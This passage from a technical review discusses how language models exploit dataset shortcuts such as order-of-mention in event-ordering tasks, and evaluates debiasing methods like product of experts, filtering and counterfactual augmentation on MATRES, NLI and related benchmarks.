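|---|---|---|---|
| earlier | earlier | before | 91 to 92 |
| earlier | later | before | 91 to 92 |
| later | earlier | after | 91 to 92 |
| later | later | after | 73.9 |

The last row contains the flashbacks that the list also presents in reverse. GPT-6-Luna had the same pattern, with 71.1 percent in that row. On pairs narrated in reverse, about three quarters of the wrong answers from DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite followed the order of narration. These results look like an order-of-mention shortcut.

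The third column shows the problem. Every question starts with the event listed first, so the correct label is *after* exactly when the list puts the later event first. List order and label are therefore the same variable, and no statistical adjustment can separate their effects. Gemini's accuracy fell to 37.5 and 23.2 percent in the two *after* rows. Sakhawat and colleagues see this as a sign that Gemini relied on list order, but a preference for answering *before* would also lower both scores.

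Gemini's answers give some evidence against a simple preference for *before*. The models also had to give each relation in the opposite direction, so a model that always answered *before* would contradict itself on every pair. Gemini contradicted itself on 21.3 percent of the pairs it answered both ways. This evidence is weaker than it seems because a model can get the second answer by reversing its first.

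For DeepSeek, the last two rows have the same label and the same list order, so neither explains the drop of about 17 points between them. The order of narration differs, but other things may too. The list and the text agree on the order of 93.3 percent of all pairs, so the two middle rows contain few pairs, and those pairs may be unusual. Flashbacks may also be harder to follow because the reader has to notice a phrase such as "had been shortlisted in July" and connect it to something told much earlier. Sakhawat and colleagues haven't measured how well annotators agree on the full set of passages, so nobody knows how much accuracy people would lose on the same pairs. The scores also leave out pairs the models failed to answer in a usable format, which make up 40 percent of the total for DeepSeek.

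If DeepSeek always followed the order of mention, it would also have done badly in the second row, where the later event comes first in the text. But it did as well there as in the first row, so the order of mention can be at most part of the explanation. It may matter only when the list points to the same answer.

Shuffling the event list and querying the model again would separate list order from the label. The passage and the true order of events stay the same, but half the pairs now appear in the opposite order, so their correct label changes from *before* to *after*. A model that follows the list order would now pick the other event as the earlier one, and a model that favors *before* would give the same label to both versions. Testing narration order takes more work, because someone has to retell the story in a different order without changing what happened.

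## What happens when flagged examples are used to change training

Retraining can test whether a shortcut caused a model's errors, as well as correct them. If a model fails on conflict examples because it relies on a pattern, training that makes the pattern less useful should raise its score on those examples without lowering its score on the rest. A small drop on the rest doesn't rule out this explanation, because the pattern is still the best guide when a text gives no other clue.

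Developers have tried three main methods. Product of experts changes how much each training example counts, filtering deletes examples, and counterfactual augmentation adds new ones.

### Product of experts

This method trains the main model together with a biased one:

1. Build a biased model that sees only the suspected cue, such as the hypothesis in NLI or the two verbs in event ordering.
2. For each training example, multiply the two models' probabilities for each label, then rescale the products so that they add up to 1.
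3. Calculate the loss from these combined probabilities and use it to update the main model.
4. After training, discard the biased model and use the main model alone.

In symbols, the combined probability of label y is

p_joint(y) = p_bias(y) · p_main(y) / Σ_k p_bias(k) · p_main(k).

An example's push on the main model is now 1 − p_joint for the correct label, instead of 1 − p_main as in ordinary training. Suppose that for "see, sick", the biased model gives the label *after* a probability of 0.9, and the main model starts at 0.5 for both labels.

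| Correct label | p_bias | p_main | p_joint | push, ordinary training | push, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *after* (usual) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| *before* (conflict) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In the earlier training set of 900 ordinary examples and 100 exceptions, the average push on the pattern's weight was initially 0.4 upward. With product of experts, each ordinary example pushes the weight up by 0.1 and each exception pushes it down by 0.9, so the average push is zero. The biased model already accounts for the pattern, so the main model gains nothing by learning it too. If the word "However" occurs in 50 of the 100 exceptions and nowhere else, the average push on its weight rises from 0.025 to 0.045.

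*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) applied this to BERT. Accuracy rose from 56.5 to 66.3 percent on the FEVER test set that pairs each claim with both labels, and rose slightly on ordinary development data. The gain on SNLI's hard subset was only 1.6 points.

### Filtering and augmentation

Fang and colleagues filtered their training data with AFLite, using 20 simple classifiers trained on random parts of the data. They deleted an example if more than 80 percent of the classifiers that hadn't been trained on it classified it correctly.

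Filtering can remove too much data. Gardner and colleagues point out that "nobody" in SNLI appears almost entirely with one label, so a filter could remove nearly every example that contains it and leave the word almost absent from training. But filtering does weaken the links between words and labels, both slight and strong. When they compared SNLI examples that *Dataset Cartography* classes as ambiguous with a random sample of the same size, far fewer words in the ambiguous set had a detectable link to a label.

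To augment the training data, Fang and colleagues took verb pairs that appeared mostly with one relation and used Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter language model, to write stories in which the two events had a different relation. For "see, sick", 16 new *before* stories would lower the bias score for *after* to 50 percent. They kept only stories in which the tenses and the order of mention didn't also favour the label.

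They labeled each story with the relation they had asked for. They judged the stories by whether training on them helped, and don't report checking whether the stories had the requested order. When they read ten examples that GPT-3.5 had written for a similar purpose, four were incomplete or didn't contain all the events.

### Small gains on MATRES

The table gives RoBERTa-large's scores on MATRES after each kind of training. The conflict scores are averages over the four patterns. The last two rows are controls. One uses Flan-T5 stories for any relation, and the other replaces words with synonyms.

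| Training method | micro-F1, all | micro-F1, conflicts | macro-F1, all | macro-F1, conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 70.8 | 58.0 | 44.9 | 31.8 |
| product of experts | 69.4 | 56.7 | 45.3 | 32.3 |
| filtering | 64.3 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 32.7 |
| counterfactual augmentation | 72.2 | 59.9 | 45.5 | 32.9 |
| stories with any relation | 72.2 | 57.9 | 43.6 | 30.0 |
| synonym replacement | 70.4 | 59.1 | 45.0 | 32.5 |

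Of the three methods, only augmentation raised micro-F1 on the conflicts, by 1.9 points. It also raised the overall score by 1.4 points, so the gap between the two scores hardly narrowed. All three methods improved the conflict score on macro-F1, Fang and colleagues' main measure, but by at most 1.1 points.

The average overstates the gain from augmentation because it gives each pattern the same weight. The largest improvement, 3.7 points, was on the grammatical link, which has only 42 conflict examples in the sample of 1,000. The score fell by 0.4 points on the 477 order-of-mention conflicts. Weighting each pattern by its number of conflicts reduces the gain from 1.9 points to about 0.8.

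The stories with any relation are the most informative control. They raised the overall score as much as the counterfactual stories did but did not change the conflict score. The overall gain therefore comes from the extra text and the gain on conflicts from the unusual relations, as expected if the model had learned the skews. The result for synonym replacement weakens this conclusion. Fang and colleagues report its conflict average as 57.8, but their scores for the four patterns average 59.1, within a point of counterfactual augmentation, even though synonym replacement only breaks up some verb pairs and adds no unusual relations.

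In product of experts, the biased model was given only the event words, so the method should have helped most on verb-pair conflicts. But the score on those rose by only 0.3 points, while it rose by 6.3 on tense conflicts and fell by 6.6 on order-of-mention conflicts. Perhaps the main model didn't rely much on verb pairs, or perhaps the biased model couldn't learn them because most are rare. A variant called learned-mixin, which learns how much weight to give the biased model on each example, did better, scoring 71.0 overall and 59.2 on conflicts.

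On TORQUE, product of experts raised F1 on verb-pair conflicts from 73.3 to 76.1, but overall F1 fell from 75.7 to 65.8, so the method fails the second half of the test. Augmentation raised overall F1 by 0.4 points and conflict F1 by 0.6. Fang and colleagues mark the improvements on MATRES as statistically significant, but not these two.

### Counterfactual examples in the prompt

A developer who can't retrain a model can put the new texts in its prompt. Fang and colleagues had a model label the relation between two events, then write a story about the same events for each relation it hadn't chosen. They asked the question again with these stories as worked examples.

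| Micro-F1 on MATRES | GPT-3.5, all | GPT-3.5, conflicts | ChatGPT, all | ChatGPT, conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no examples | 53.3 | 30.6 | 39.8 | 29.3 |
| stories for every relation | 45.6 | 34.5 | 45.7 | 34.7 |
| stories for the relations not chosen | 51.3 | 35.4 | 49.3 | 36.1 |

Most of the gain on conflicts came from having any stories at all. The method also steers a model away from its first answer, since no worked example has that label. GPT-3.5 had answered *before* 97 percent of the time, so its examples almost never included *before*. A model that became less likely to answer *before* would improve on the conflicts even if its reading comprehension did not, because the conflicts contain more of the other labels.

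### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *DBR*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model's answer depend less on the words that influence it most. They used integrated gradients to find those words and trained a biased model on them alone. The more confident the biased model was about an example, the more likely they were to mask those words in it. They then trained the main model to give similar probabilities for the masked and original text. The table compares this method with two older ones on BERT-base.

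| Accuracy, percent | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 84.5 | 62.4 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| product of experts | 80.7 | 68.5 | not reported | not reported |
| less weight on biased examples | 81.4 | 68.6 | 85.2 | 57.4 |
| masking | 84.5 | 68.6 | 90.7 | 41.8 |

All three methods gained about 6 points on HANS, but only masking did so without a loss on MultiNLI. On PAWS, the method that gave biased examples less weight gained far more than masking, but it lost almost 6 points on QQP. Li and colleagues took some of the older results from other papers, so differences in training may explain part of the contrast. Masking would also be hard to apply to event order, because the most influential words may be the two events in the question.

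In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) reported that a small ELECTRA model's agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9 to 45.0 percent, while its accuracy on SNLI fell only from 89.3 to 89.1 percent. The method weights each example by roughly 1/c^1.5, where c is the hypothesis-only model's highest probability for any label, rather than multiplying probabilities as the title suggests.

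This weight is the same whether the hypothesis-only model is right or wrong. If that model assigns 90 percent probability to *contradiction* and the correct label is *entailment*, a true product of experts would make the example count for more, but Mathew's formula makes it count for less. The fall in agreement is also hard to interpret. A perfect model would still agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever the hypothesis-only model was right, and Mathew gives the latter's accuracy as 57.7 percent in some places and 45.8 percent in another. Mathew reports no score on SNLI's hard subset, which would have tested the method more directly.

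### The pattern remains inside the model

A model that does better on conflict examples may still encode information about the pattern. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained BERT in several ways and then probed its representations. One probe predicted whether the hypothesis was an unbroken run of words from the premise. They measured success by compression, the number of bits needed to record the probe's answers without the representation divided by the number needed with it. Higher compression means the information is easier to extract.

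The most successful method in this test used debiased focal loss, which Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had introduced. It multiplies the main model's loss on each example by (1 − p_bias)², where p_bias is the biased model's probability for the correct label. The multiplier is 0.01 for an ordinary example with a p_bias of 0.9 and 0.81 for a conflict example with a p_bias of 0.1, so the conflict example counts 81 times as much if the main model's loss on both is the same.

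| BERT trained on MultiNLI | accuracy on HANS non-entailment (subsequence), percent | compression |
|---|---|---|
| before training on MultiNLI | not applicable | 1.9 |
| ordinary training | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| product of experts | 17.4 | 4.2 |
| debiased focal loss | 57.6 | 4.7 |

In the product-of-experts row, the biased model uses hand-chosen overlap features, and in the last row it is a very small language model. In both cases the main model made fewer of the expected errors, but the pattern was clearer in its representation.

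Mendelson and Belinkov found a positive correlation between robustness and compression in six of seven combinations of dataset and pattern, the exception being negation words on MultiNLI. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, too few for any to be statistically significant on its own. They found stronger evidence within a single method, debiased focal loss, where raising the exponent from 1 to 4 made the overlap patterns easier to extract.

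They add that this isn't necessarily bad. A model has to recognise overlap to treat overlapping sentences with more care, and negation is part of what a sentence means. The result does show, however, that a successfully repaired model hasn't forgotten the pattern. Further training on skewed data might bring the shortcut back quickly, though they didn't test this.

In their five ordinary training runs, accuracy on HANS's lexical-overlap non-entailment examples averaged 38.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points. A gain of a few points on HANS may therefore come from the random starting point.

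### Methods that need exceptions

Filtering and product of experts can only make better use of exceptions already in the training data. Reif and Schwartz removed the minority examples of each cluster from training sets, then tested two related methods on the remaining data. One gave less weight to examples that were easy for a weak model, and the other kept the one-third of examples on which the model's confidence varied most.

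| RoBERTa-large, accuracy on conflicts, percent | MultiNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| biased training set | 50.5 | 31.3 |
| less weight on easy examples | 50.7 | 33.1 |
| most variable third only | 51.4 | 32.5 |
| full training set | 71.9 | 73.5 |

Neither method recovered even 2 points of the lost accuracy. Product of experts was not tested, but its arithmetic suggests the same limit. If a pattern always predicts the right label in training, the biased model's probability for that label approaches 1 and the updates to the main model approach zero, so the main model learns little from those examples.

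### How often an edit should change the label

Augmentation can supply the missing exceptions, but it can also reproduce the skew. Gardner and colleagues define edit sensitivity, s, as the probability that an edit changed the label, given that a pattern is present in the edited text. Take a pattern with a bias score of b that survives the edit. With two labels, and if the edit's effect doesn't depend on the original label, its score among the edited texts is

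b(1 − s) + (1 − b)s.

For b = 0.9, this gives 0.9 if edits never change the label, 0.5 if they change it half the time, and 0.1 if they always change it. Gardner and colleagues prove more generally that, under strong independence assumptions, edits to skewed data remove the link if they change the label half the time. The only other way to remove it is to reverse every feature in every text, which makes no sense for language.

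They checked this on the edited examples from the earlier contrast-set study. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the median sensitivity was 0.43, and almost no word in the edited questions had a detectable link to an answer. In IMDb, every edit changed the label, and the words were as skewed toward one label after editing as before. This is probably because an editor who turns a positive review into a negative one replaces "amazing" with "terrible", which leaves each word with its usual label.

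Gardner and colleagues treat the rule as a guideline, because people who edit text can't satisfy its independence assumptions. The rule also applies to the edited texts alone. For example, if an editor keeps "see, sick" in place and always reverses the order of events, the scores are 90 percent *after* in the originals and 10 percent in the edits, and training on both together gives an even balance. Always changing the label therefore does no harm when the pattern stays in the text. Their comparison also uses only counts, since they didn't train models on the edited data.

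### The limits of balancing

Reif and Schwartz cite Schwartz and Stanovsky's 2022 argument that dataset builders may never be able to remove all such biases. The number of word combinations makes this plausible. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, which form some 392 million pairs, far more than even careful editing could balance across its 570,000 examples. Feng and colleagues' code words showed that balancing single words isn't enough.

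Balancing every pattern could also be a poor goal, because it would remove correlations that competent readers rely on, such as the one between tense and the order of events. A developer therefore has to decide which patterns to balance.

### Why the repair needs a different test

Fang and colleagues used the same kind of bias score to choose verb pairs for augmentation and to select the conflict subsets. The training and test texts were separate, so the model hadn't seen the answers. But the augmentation targeted the same kind of bias that the subsets test, so scores on those subsets could improve even if the model read no better.

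Suppose a developer adds 40 *before* stories to the 20 "see, sick" examples:

| "see, sick" in training | before | after | majority label | pattern-only model on old conflicts | on old ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original data | 2 | 18 | *after* | 0% | 100% |
| with 40 new stories | 42 | 18 | *before* | 100% | 0% |

A model that uses only the verb pair now gets every old conflict example right. It still relies on the pattern as much as before, but in the opposite direction. The developer would notice this by checking the ordinary examples, or by recalculating the bias scores from the new training data, which would turn those ordinary examples into the conflicts. With fewer stories, the model could have no preference for either order, which would close the gap between ordinary and conflict examples but still leave it unable to work out the order from the text.

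A second problem is that repeated use of the subset can inflate the reported accuracy. A developer may try several numbers of stories, weights or filters and keep the version that does best on the conflict examples. If ten versions each had a true accuracy of 60 percent and made unrelated errors, the best score on 148 conflict examples would average about 66 percent. Real versions share many errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but it could still account for much of a 1.9-point gain.

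To keep repeated selection from inflating the final score, the developer can set aside part of the conflict subset before starting and score only the final model on it. A model that has learned the reversed pattern could still do well on that part, so the final test should also include contrast sets, where a model that follows any fixed preference gets one version of the example wrong. It also helps to test patterns that played no part in the repair. In Fang and colleagues' study, the grammatical link is the only such pattern, because they chose the stories by verb pairs and filtered them by tense and order of mention. Augmentation did best on the grammatical link, but if they scored RoBERTa on the sample of 1,000, its gain of 3.7 points amounts to one or two of the 42 examples.
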